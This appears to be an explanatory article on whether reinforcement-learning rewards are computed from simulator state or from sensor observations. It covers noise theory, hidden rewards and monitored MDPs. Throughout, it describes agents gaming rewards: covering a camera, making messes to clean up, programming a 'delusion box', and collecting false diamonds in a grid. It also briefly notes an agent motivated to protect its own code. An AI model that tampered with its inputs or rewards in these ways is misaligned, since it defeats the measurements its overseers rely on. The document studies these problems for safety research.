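# Rewards computed from sensor observations or from simulator state: what changes in learning and in the risk of exploitation

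## What a reward can be computed from: the state of the world or the sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer has to decide what the reward is computed from, but doesn't have to specify how to do the task. If a robot should push a block into a hole, the reward could depend on the block's actual position or on whether the block appears to be in the hole in a camera image. A simulator can supply either, but a physical robot usually has only the image. The image can misrepresent the block's position by accident, and the robot may also be able to cause such errors.

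### States, observations and policies

The state, written s, is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including where every object is, how fast it is moving, and whether anything covers the camera. An observation, written o, is a sensor's reading of the state. In the simplest case, each state produces exactly one observation, o = O(s), as when a fixed camera turns a scene into a picture. A noisy sensor can produce different observations from the same state. Most observations leave out part of the state, as when a camera above a table shows the top of a block but little of what is under it.

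The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as a mapping from the history (all the actions and observations so far) to probabilities for the next action. The history matters because a single image may not show the full state of the world. For example, a block now hidden behind the gripper may have been visible a second ago. An agent can condense its history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given that history.

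These parts together make up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. If the agent can read the state itself, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. In both cases the trainer looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, writes as a discounted sum:

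J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many attempts, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from, so the same algorithm will maximise a number read from the simulator's memory or one that a program computes from a photograph.

### Reading the reward from the state or from a picture

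A state-based reward, R(s), is computed from the simulator's internal variables, and an observation-based reward, R(o), from sensor readings. For example, the standard task for one simulated humanoid is to stand up, and the simulator's built-in reward is based on the height of the body's centre of mass. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained the humanoid on other poses with a reward computed from rendered images of its body. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scored how well each image matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Used this way, CLIP is a visual reward model, a trained model that scores images or video of a task. A more recent visual reward model, *Rewarding DINO* (2026), takes two images and a written goal and outputs a single number.

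An observation-based reward is also a function of the state, since the picture o is a function O(s) of the state and so R(o) = R(O(s)). The difference is that the camera loses information. If two states produce the same picture, an observation-based reward must give them the same number, even if the block is in the hole in one and behind it in the other. States that are equally good for the task can also get different numbers because they look different. When Rocamonde and colleagues gave the humanoid and its background more realistic colours, without moving the camera, success at learning to kneel rose from 36% to 91%. Changing the colours would not have affected a reward computed from joint angles.

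A reward computed from either source can differ from the one the designer intends. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which the designer wants maximised, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, maps the true reward to the observed reward. The two are equal where the measurement is sound. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and there the function returns the maximum reward whatever the true reward is.

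### Why a simulator gives the state away

A simulator must keep the state in memory because it computes each moment from the previous one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists some variables that a trainer can read from a simulator but a physical robot cannot measure directly: exact velocities of the robot's links, contact forces, the position and orientation of objects, the shape of the terrain, and the parameters that generated the scene. Such variables are called privileged state when the trainer has access to them and the deployed agent does not. A reward computed from them can be one line of code, such as "1 if the block's centre is within a centimetre of the hole's centre, otherwise 0". It needs no camera or rendering, and it is exact about the simulated world.

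A physical workshop has no such memory to read, so somebody has to measure the block's position. That measurement is itself an observation, subject to the instrument's errors. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) treats limited access to the dynamics or the reward as normal in robotics.

The piano-playing robot hand in *HandelBot* (2026) shows how a reward that is easy to compute in simulation can be harder to compute in the real world. Its simulated reward increases when the hand presses the right notes and when the correct finger is near the correct key, and it includes a penalty for energy use. The term for being near the key is a dense reward, meaning that it gives feedback throughout the task and not only at the end. The simulator already has the positions needed to calculate the distance from finger to key, but on a real piano this takes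 extra sensors or an estimate from images. *HandelBot* cites the difficulty of getting dense rewards and fast parallel practice in the real world as the reason for training in simulation first. The policy did well in simulation but worse on the real hand, because the simulated controller and keys did not behave quite like the real ones.

### Four combinations of policy input and reward input

The policy and the reward can use different information. The agent might act on camera images while a program checks the simulator's state for success, or the other way round.

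The reward and the policy can both use the simulator's state. *VIRAL* (2025), a system for humanoid robots that walk, grasp and carry objects, first uses the reward to train a "teacher" policy on privileged state. The simulator renders no images during this stage, which saves a lot of computation. A "student" policy that receives only camera images and the robot's readings of its own body then learns to imitate the teacher's actions. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) also trains a teacher and then a student in this way.

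An image-based policy can also train directly on a state-based reward. In *SRPO* (2025), robot policies take a camera image and a verbal instruction, and at the end of an attempt the environment gives a reward that depends on whether the sequence of states achieved the instructed goal. This suits a robot that will have only cameras outside the simulator, because the policy trains with the inputs it will have later and the reward is still exact. *SRPO* also adds a reward computed from the observations to get some information from failed attempts, so a single training run can use both kinds of reward.

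The opposite pairing, a state-based policy with an image-based reward, is useful when the simulator has all the variables but nobody can write the reward rule in terms of them. For example, sitting in the lotus position is easy to describe in words but hard to define in joint angles. The CLIP experiments replaced the environment's reward with an image-based one in otherwise standard training software. If the humanoid policy keeps its usual input, a list of body positions and velocities, only the reward depends on images.

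On physical robots, the policy and the reward often both depend on images. In the real-robot tasks of *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), an arm's policy receives a camera image, compressed to 512 numbers, plus five numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. The feedback comes from ratings by vision-language models, which process images and text together. "Image-based" policies rarely use images alone, because a robot can measure its own joints quite well and needs the camera only for the rest of the world.

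Many systems also have a critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come and is easy to confuse with the reward. The trainer uses the critic's predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and discards the critic after training. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the critic receives the full simulator state while the policy receives camera images. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. Giving the critic the state makes its predictions easier to learn, but it does not change what earns reward, so it offers no protection if the reward is computed from a misleading image.

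Camera images sometimes leave out little of the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) objects that the images in the 2017 experiments showed practically the whole workspace unobstructed, so they encoded the state in a larger form. We can infer little from such results about a camera that misses part of the state.

### Four ways the number can go wrong

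In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues explained the danger with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for not seeing any messes, it can collect the full reward by closing its eyes while the office stays dirty. It could also cover a mess with something opaque. If they instead reward cleaning up messes, a robot with perfect eyesight can earn more by making messes to clean up.

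The robot that closes its eyes and the robot that makes messes are both engaged in proxy exploitation, also called reward hacking, which means raising the observed reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. A sharper camera would not fix either problem. The first robot corrupts the information used to compute the reward, while the second exploits a bad reward rule even though the information is accurate.

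A bad reward rule can be exploited even when no sensor is involved, so state-based rewards are as vulnerable to this problem as any other kind. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues use as an example, an agent learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

Random sensor noise is a milder fault. Chance errors in both directions average out over many attempts, and most reinforcement learning methods allow for them. The same 2017 paper explains that corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The boat scores highly on every lap, so collecting more data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong behavior.

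Closing the eyes is input tampering, which means changing what the reward function receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as pushing the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. This definition covers a robot that holds a photograph in front of its lens. The camera still works, but its picture no longer gives information about the room. A robot that turns its head also changes the picture, but designers normally mean to allow that. Inspecting the camera is therefore not enough to establish whether tampering took place; one also has to know what the designer intended the picture to show.

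The remaining fault occurs when an agent alters the reward program itself. A reward function is software, so an agent with access to the computer running it could rewrite the code or overwrite its output. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an agent could in principle use this to set its own score. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of such tampering somewhat contrived and left open whether careful software design would be enough to prevent it.

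The literature does not classify these faults consistently. Leike and colleagues use "reward gaming" for the exploitation of a flawed reward function and "reward tampering" for interference with the process around it, whether with the code, the human feedback or the observations. The term "wireheading" is used even less consistently. Everitt and colleagues (2019) mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extends it to the observation channel. The labels matter less than the remedies, which differ. Leike and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model can in principle solve gaming, but that tampering may call for better protection of the hardware and software.

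A reward computed directly from simulator state doesn't use sensors, so sensor noise and tampering with sensor inputs can't distort it. For example, the agent can change a block's stored position only by moving the block. However, the reward rule may still be a bad one, and the agent may still be able to alter the program that computes the reward.

### A block, a hole and a camera

An example with invented numbers shows how input tampering can reverse an agent's preferences. A robot gets one attempt to put a block into a hole. It can push the block, which works 60% of the time, or cover the camera, which never gets the block into the hole but produces an image that is read as "done" 90% of the time. When the camera is clear, the reading is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the block went in. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

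With a state-based reward, pushing is worth 0.60 on average and covering the camera is worth 0. With an observation-based reward, pushing earns a "done" in 95% of its successes and in 5% of its failures:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59

| Action | Average state-based reward | Average observation-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 0.90 |

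The preferred action changes from pushing to covering the camera. Yet a test on a thousand pushes with the camera uncovered would correctly find that the camera is about 95% accurate. About two in a hundred such pushes produce a false positive, a failed attempt that the reward scores as a success, compared with ninety in a hundred attempts in which the camera is covered.

The camera's 5% error rate is almost irrelevant to why covering the lens scores higher than pushing. If a push succeeds with probability p, its average observed reward is 0.05 + 0.90p, which rises with p. A technique that works 80% of the time would score 0.77, compared with 0.59 for ordinary pushing, so the noisy camera still ranks ways of pushing correctly. A camera that made no errors when its view was clear would raise the score for ordinary pushing only to 0.60, still far below the 0.90 for covering the lens. With the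 original camera, pushing would have to succeed more than 94% of the time to score higher than covering the lens.

A corrupt state can have a high observed reward and little or no true reward. Covering the camera, for example, produces a gap of 0.90 between the two. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues considered a kind of assumption that would keep the observed reward close to the true one, but they rejected it because all of their own examples violated it.

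These figures show which action yields a higher reward, but an agent still has to discover that action. A robot will keep pushing the block if its arm cannot reach the lens or if it never happens to try covering the lens during training.

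## Theory of learning when the reward is seen, inferred or hidden

Suppose the robot's arm cannot reach the lens, so it can only push the block. The source of its reward still affects how much practice the robot needs and, in some environments, whether practice helps at all.

### Random errors in the reward

Take a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a sensor that reports the wrong result with probability e, whatever the agent did. A policy that succeeds with probability p receives a 1 for every success that the sensor reads correctly and every failure that it misreads:

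average observed reward = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

At e = 5% this is 0.05 + 0.90p, the formula for pushing in front of the uncovered camera. As in that example, the better of two policies still scores higher on average as long as e is below 50%. But the errors shrink the gap between their average scores to 1 − 2e times its original size, so it takes more attempts to detect.

The number of attempts needed to tell two average rewards apart is roughly proportional to the variance of a single reward divided by the square of the gap between the averages. For policies that succeed about half the time, reward errors at rate e hardly change the variance but multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, so the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

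| Error rate | Observed gap between policies with 60% and 70% success | Attempts needed, relative to an exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 15% | 7 points | 2 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6 times |
| 45% | 1 point | 100 times |

This rule underestimates how many more attempts are needed when success is rare, as it often is early in training. If a policy succeeds about 2% of the time, a 5% error rate roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. About seven in ten of the rewards of 1 that the policy receives are for failures misread as successes.

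Many sensors err more in one direction than the other. With a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate n, a true success rate p gives an average observed reward of f + (1 − f − n)p. The slope, J = 1 − f − n, is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects the training of language models on problems that a program can check, such as coding exercises. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this analysis, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, does not drift if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers take over if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors therefore affect how long training takes but not the final accuracy.

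Checker errors can slow learning a lot. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false negatives (correct answers marked wrong), it falls in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% then takes about a hundred times the training time already spent, compared with ten times for a perfect checker. False positives alone don't have this effect, because they occur only on wrong answers, and few of those remain late in training.

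Experiments on language models mostly agree. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score a model reached during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%. At 50% the reward contains no information about correctness, so 0.781 serves as a baseline, and most of the advantage over it remained at 30%. These are peak scores, nearly all from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

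In practice, the two kinds of error have different effects even at the same J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such training, reports that a model in the Python experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

If the false-positive rate f and the false-negative rate n are known, a trainer can remove the bias by using (observed reward − f)/(1 − f − n) as the reward. This averages 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a correction of this kind and another that needs only the false-negative rate, and both improved training. But dividing by 1 − f − n increases the noise by the same factor as the gap between the average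 rewards for success and failure, so the correction does not restore the information lost to the errors.

All these results assume that the error rates are the same for every policy. Suppose one way of pushing keeps the hole in view and succeeds 60% of the time, which earns an average reward of 0.59 with the 5% camera. Another way succeeds only 40% of the time, but the arm blocks the view and the camera reads half of the failures as successes. It earns 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.68. The worse policy has the higher reward, and more data only makes the robot more likely to choose it. The errors no longer average out, even though nobody has manipulated anything. The corrupt reward channel of Everitt and colleagues, discussed in the next section, allows for such errors.

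### Different states behind the same image

A state-based reward has no sensor errors. But if the policy acts on images, situations that look the same can have different rewards, which makes the reward hard to predict.

For example, a robot might take either a full or an empty bottle from a shelf and earn a reward of 1 for delivering a full one. The camera shows which bottle it grasps, but the closed gripper then hides the contents until delivery. The robot stores only the latest image, and so far it has taken each kind of bottle half the time. The critic, which predicts future reward, must therefore assign the same value to full and empty bottles in transit, and its best estimate is the average, 0.5.

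The error then spreads to earlier situations, because in temporal-difference learning, the usual training method, the critic learns the value of each situation from its own prediction for the next one. Grasping the full bottle and grasping the empty one both lead to a situation valued at 0.5, so the two grasps end up with the same value after any number of deliveries, even though the camera could tell the grasps apart. Waiting for the actual delivery before updating would fix this small example, but it makes the estimates noisier over long tasks.

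An asymmetric actor-critic avoids the problem by giving the simulator's state to the critic but not to the policy (the "actor"). The critic can value a full bottle in transit at 1 and an empty one at 0, so the two grasps get the right values. The 2021 paper on unbiased asymmetric learning found that the original version can bias training because its critic receives only the state. The policy's next action depends on its memory, which the state does not include, so the critic needs the memory as well as the state.

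For years the method had more practical success than theory behind it. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, supplied an explanation by comparing upper bounds on the critic's error after a finite amount of training. For a critic without the state the bound is

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The first term comes from limited training and shrinks with more updates. The second depends on how well the chosen type of function can represent the true values. The third, ε_shift, arises because situations occur with different frequencies in the training samples than among the situations that follow them. The aliasing term, ε_alias, sums over future steps the distance between the belief based on the agent's entire history and the belief based only on its memory. In the bottle example, the history makes the contents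 certain, but the memory leaves them at fifty-fifty. The aliasing term is zero for a critic that receives both state and memory, and a related term disappears from the bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

The proof covers critics that are linear in fixed features and a memory whose update rule does not change during training. It compares two upper bounds, which is weaker than showing that one algorithm always learns faster. Lambrechts and colleagues also point to a possible drawback. Because the policy cannot use the hidden state, it may fit the state-aware critic's estimates less closely than those of a critic without the state. Neither kind of critic changes which policy is best, and the hoped-for benefit of including the state is faster learning.

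If the delivery camera cannot see the contents of the bottles either, an observation-based reward would be the same for full and empty ones. The task would be easier to learn because the critic would have no difference in reward to average out. But the robot would quickly learn to deliver empty bottles as well as full ones.

### Whether it pays to look

If the shelf holds two opaque bottles and only one is full, a robot that picks at random gets an average state-based reward of 0.5. If it first shakes a bottle and this identifies the full one 90% of the time, its average rises to 0.9. Shaking therefore adds 0.4 to the average reward, less any reward lost to the delay, even though shaking is not part of the reward rule.

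Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets out the general theory. An agent that has a belief b about the state can rate an action by its average reward under that belief:

R(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), summed over all states s

The value of an observation is the difference between the best average reward the agent can reach after updating its belief and the best it can reach without the update. This value is never negative for an optimal agent, because the agent can always ignore the observation.

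With an observation-based reward, the same shake may be worth nothing. If the reward program checks only for a bottle on the tray in the final image, both bottles score 1 and shaking wastes time. Learning what is in the bottle becomes useful again when the contents affect a later image that is scored, as when somebody pours the drink in view of the camera. Wei's equations also cover this case, by converting an observation-based reward into a state-based one that gives each state the average score of the images it may produce. The agent then benefits from learning about the hidden state only to the extent that the state changes those scores. Some observation-based rewards even penalise looking. For example, a cleaning robot that loses a point for every visible mess loses points when it turns towards a dirty corner.

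The agent also has to plan for what it will learn. One common shortcut is to assume that the full state will become visible at the next step, but an agent that does this never acts just to gather information. Teacher-student training can have a similar defect. A teacher that reads the simulator's state knows which bottle is full and never shakes one to find out, so the student has no shaking to imitate. Lambrechts and colleagues cite earlier work showing that imitating a privileged policy can be suboptimal for this kind of reason. An image-based policy trained directly on the state-based reward can still discover shaking.

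Designers can also give the agent a bonus for gaining information. Active inference, a theory of behaviour with roots in neuroscience, includes such a bonus in its objective. Wei shows that the bonus can partly compensate for planning that ignores future observations, but can also distract the agent from the task if the weights are wrong.

### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

In the settings covered so far, someone could compute the reward during training. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) considers agents that never receive the reward and have to estimate it from observations. She begins with a case in which they cannot estimate it.

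The world has a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two buttons. In one version of the world, the left button always leads to the good state and the right button to the bad one. In the other version, the buttons are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which version it is in. No mistake is permanent, since the correct button leads to the good state from anywhere. But every state produces the same observation, so the agent can press buttons forever without finding out which one is correct. If a simulator reported the reward, the agent would find out after one press.

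One repair is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history so far, which the agent can compute. In the two-button world, with both versions equally likely, this expected value is always 1/2. Kosoy shows that every policy has the same expected total reward before and after the replacement, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The replacement does not preserve regret, the amount by which an agent's total reward falls short of that of a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, every policy has an expected total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A reference agent that knows the correct button earns 0.5 at the start and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the regret before the replacement is 4.5. After the replacement, the reference agent also gets 1/2 per step, because the new reward is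 computed as if nobody knew the version. The regret is then 0, which is a perfect score on a standard measure of learning, even for an agent that has learned nothing.

Kosoy's solution is to let rewards differ only between states that an agent could tell apart by observation. She defines an instrumental state by the probabilities of all future observations for every way of acting. These probabilities are the same in the good and bad states of the two-button world, so the two are one instrumental state and must have the same reward.

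An instrumental reward function assigns a number to every instrumental state and has to meet two conditions. It must be continuous, so states that behave almost identically for a long time get almost the same reward. It must also be affine, which means that for any instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

The mixture on the left behaves like μ with probability p and like ν otherwise. No experiment can distinguish it from a lottery between μ and ν, so a reward that differed between the mixture and the lottery would again depend on something unobservable.

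Kosoy then proves that these functions are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate. An experiment here is a way of acting that is certain to stop, followed by a bounded score for the resulting record of actions and observations. The average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began, but a single run may give a poor estimate and may spoil what it measures. In one of her examples, an agent shapes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them triggers machinery that ruins them.

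In another of her examples, the reward is hidden but the state is not. A robot has to sort balls of solid gold and solid silver into bins by weight. It can see the colour, size and position of every ball, so its observations give it the full state, but it does not know which metal is heavier. It therefore cannot tell whether a gold ball in the "heavy" bin counts as a success. A sharper camera would not help it find out, but it could weigh the balls and then sort by colour alone.

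Her regret bound covers cases like this one. It assumes finitely many states and actions, full observation of the state by the agent, a known rule linking rewards to instrumental states, and a prior over the ways the world might work. The experiment must end within a bounded average time. The bound is also informative only if the long-run loss from a bad position is limited, which excludes irreversible disasters, and if the set of possible reward functions is not too complex. Under these conditions, some policies have an average regret per step that goes to zero as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows.

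Regret per step falls more slowly as the horizon grows if the agent has to run experiments to learn the reward. Ignoring logarithms, it scales with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent perceives the reward directly. If we also ignore constants, regret per step at a horizon of a million steps is 0.01 for the hidden reward and 0.001 for the visible one.

Instrumental rewards also leave out some goals people might want to give a machine. For example, a bodyguard robot might need to sacrifice itself to save someone, but Kosoy notes that her definition does not seem to support strategies that destroy the agent for the sake of what happens afterwards.

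### Rewards that appear only sometimes

In many real settings, the agent sees its reward only some of the time. If a household robot spills water, for example, its owner may tell it that this was wrong, but only when the owner is at home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor to the environment. The environment produces a reward after every action, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, such as "owner at home", and the agent may be able to influence them, sometimes by accepting a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximise all the rewards, including those it never sees.

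A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. In one example, a round trip between places A and B gives a reward of −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, while a round trip between B and C totals 0. The agent can choose on each leg whether to be monitored. If it counts missing rewards as 0, it will ask for monitoring only on the leg that gives 2 and conclude that the trip between A and B totals 2, when it actually totals −8. A monitor that limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, can also mislead the agent, because both round trips then appear to total 0.

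Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach any combined state of environment and monitor from any other. Every environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. A covered camera that reports "done" violates this last condition.

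The experiments used grids of nine cells, with rewards of 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for penalty cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that treated missing rewards as 0 walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and used monitoring just before reaching the goal. An agent that skipped updates when the reward was missing came to depend on the monitor. It used monitoring wherever it could, and where it had to press a button to start monitoring, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off. Two versions with separate value estimates for the environment and the monitor solved two of the three grids.

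Only one algorithm solved all three. It kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell and used that average whenever the reward was missing. An agent that always saw the reward still learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy. The difference was larger in more complicated environments.

If the monitor never shows the reward, the agent cannot learn the best policy, as in Kosoy's two-button world. Parisi and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when only some rewards stay hidden forever. It might, for instance, learn in a monitored kitchen that spilling water is bad, and apply this when it waters plants without a monitor. A table of averages cannot do that, because it keeps a separate entry for every situation.

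### An equivalent reward always exists, but may be too complicated to use

Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that for any objective defined on the state, there is a reward defined on actions and observations such that optimising one is equivalent to optimising the other. This seems to remove the whole difference between the two kinds of reward. The equivalent reward is R(b, a), the average reward for action a under the agent's belief b. It is a function of the agent's history because the history determines the belief.

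The robot that pushes the block can serve as an example. Before it looks, it believes with probability 0.60 that a push has worked. The camera errs 5% of the time, so an image that reads "done" raises the belief to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97, and an image that reads "not done" lowers it to 0.03/0.41, or about 0.07. If the robot receives its belief as the reward, the average is

0.59 × 0.97 + 0.41 × 0.07 ≈ 0.60

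which equals the average state-based reward for pushing. Covering the lens would earn 0, since a correct belief does not rise when the robot knows that the picture is fake. (A later section examines this as a safeguard.)

The belief-based reward is correct because it draws on much more than the image, including how often pushes work, how often the camera errs and what the robot did beforehand. Over a long task it must account for every earlier action and observation, and Amodei and colleagues warned that such long-term dependencies often make this kind of reward prohibitively hard to use.

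Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, make the same point about learning. Rewriting the problem in terms of beliefs does not solve it, because the history grows with every step and the possible beliefs form a continuum. They analyse an approximation that keeps only the last few actions and observations. Its error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept if each new observation brings any two starting beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If every step removes 10% of the disagreement, about 12% remains after 20 steps. The condition fails if the robot watches a block go into one of two boxes and the lids then stay closed, because no later observation can replace its memory of which box the block went into.

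Even an exact belief-based reward cannot supply information that the observations lack. In the two-button world the equivalent reward exists and equals 1/2 forever.

That negative result holds for every learner, including a neural network of any size, because no algorithm can use information it never receives. The positive theorems are much harder to apply to neural networks. Parisi and colleagues' proof is for a learner that uses a table and explores without limit. Lambrechts and colleagues' bound assumes that successive policies keep visiting whatever the best policy would visit. A network trains for a limited time and may stop exploring early. It also uses the same weights for many situations, so an error in one situation can change its behaviour in others. Training may therefore fail to find a good policy even when one exists.

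The noise formula can be compared with results from trained networks. Gupta and Joshi report on an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fraction of the questions in mathematics training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a standard test when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, against 76% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

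## Theory of when fooling the sensor pays more than doing the task

In most of the results so far, the sensor's error rates did not depend on what the agent did. An agent that can change them may get more reward that way than by doing the task, as when covering the lens scored 0.90 and pushing the block scored 0.59. Theorists have studied which agents would do this, and whether an agent that knows its rewards may be false can avoid being misled.

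### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent with complete control over its own senses. Each observation from an inner environment passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other, at every step and without penalty.

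Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different objectives, all based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by a prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected future score. No computer could run it, but theorists can use it to work out what an objective leads to when learning and planning have no limits.

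The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as one component of the observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It has to discover the box first. Let P be its estimate of the probability that a box exists, and r the average reward for honest work in a world with a box. Using the box earns at least P, even if it earns nothing in worlds without one. Honest work earns at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore switches to the box at the latest when

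P > 1/(2 − r)

If doing the task earns an average reward of 0.6, the agent switches by the time it is about 71% sure of the box. If the average is 0.9, it switches by the time it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the score. If doing the task takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, faking has the higher expected score whenever the probability that the box exists is above 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce an easily predicted sequence in place of the less predictable observations from the world.

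Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It scores by ruling out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They support their results with arguments, but fully prove only some of them. The knowledge-seeking agent is little use to somebody who wants a block in a hole, because its objective doesn't favour that over a block on the floor.

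In the paper's next setting, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. In one simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is already at the maximum and only a change to its program could lower it, so it still has to watch the world for threats.

### The path from the action to the false reading

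Real agents have much less control over their sensors. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, model an agent that can alter its observations only by acting in the world. The observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where S is the state and Θ is the relation between the features that matter for the task and the sensor's reading. For the block robot, Θ would include whether anything covers the lens. The agent's actions can change both S and Θ, and the reward program receives only O. Input tampering means moving Θ outside its intended range.

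Everitt and colleagues draw these dependencies as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. Two paths lead from an action to a later reward:

- action → state → observation → reward
- action → relation → observation → reward

The agent can raise its reward by pushing the block, which changes the state, or by covering the lens, which changes the relation between the state and what the camera sees. In the paper's terms, the agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its observed reward.

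In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four cells, above it and to its right, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special cell adds a false diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a false rock. These false images follow the agent around, like small pictures taped to a lens. Trying to add a fifth false image removes them all.

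The grid contains one real diamond, which the agent could push into the goal area in a few moves. But the agent earns the most observed reward by collecting false diamonds until they fill its view and then walking to the goal area.

The result changes if the reward program reads the state directly. The observation then affects the reward only through the agent's next action:

relation → observation → next action → state → reward

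Everitt and colleagues use the general rule that if every path from a quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing that quantity only by making it more informative. An agent with a state-based reward may therefore have a reason to wipe the lens but none to cover it, provided the reward rule does not itself depend on the lens.

These diagrams can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one quantity can affect another. For example, if a covered camera read "done" in 50% of attempts instead of 90%, the block robot's diagram would look the same, but pushing would yield more reward, at 0.59, than covering the camera. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. This holds only if the diagram is accurate. A designer who overlooks a loose cable that the robot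 could use to pull the camera round will leave out an arrow.

### When the agent needs the sensor it would spoil

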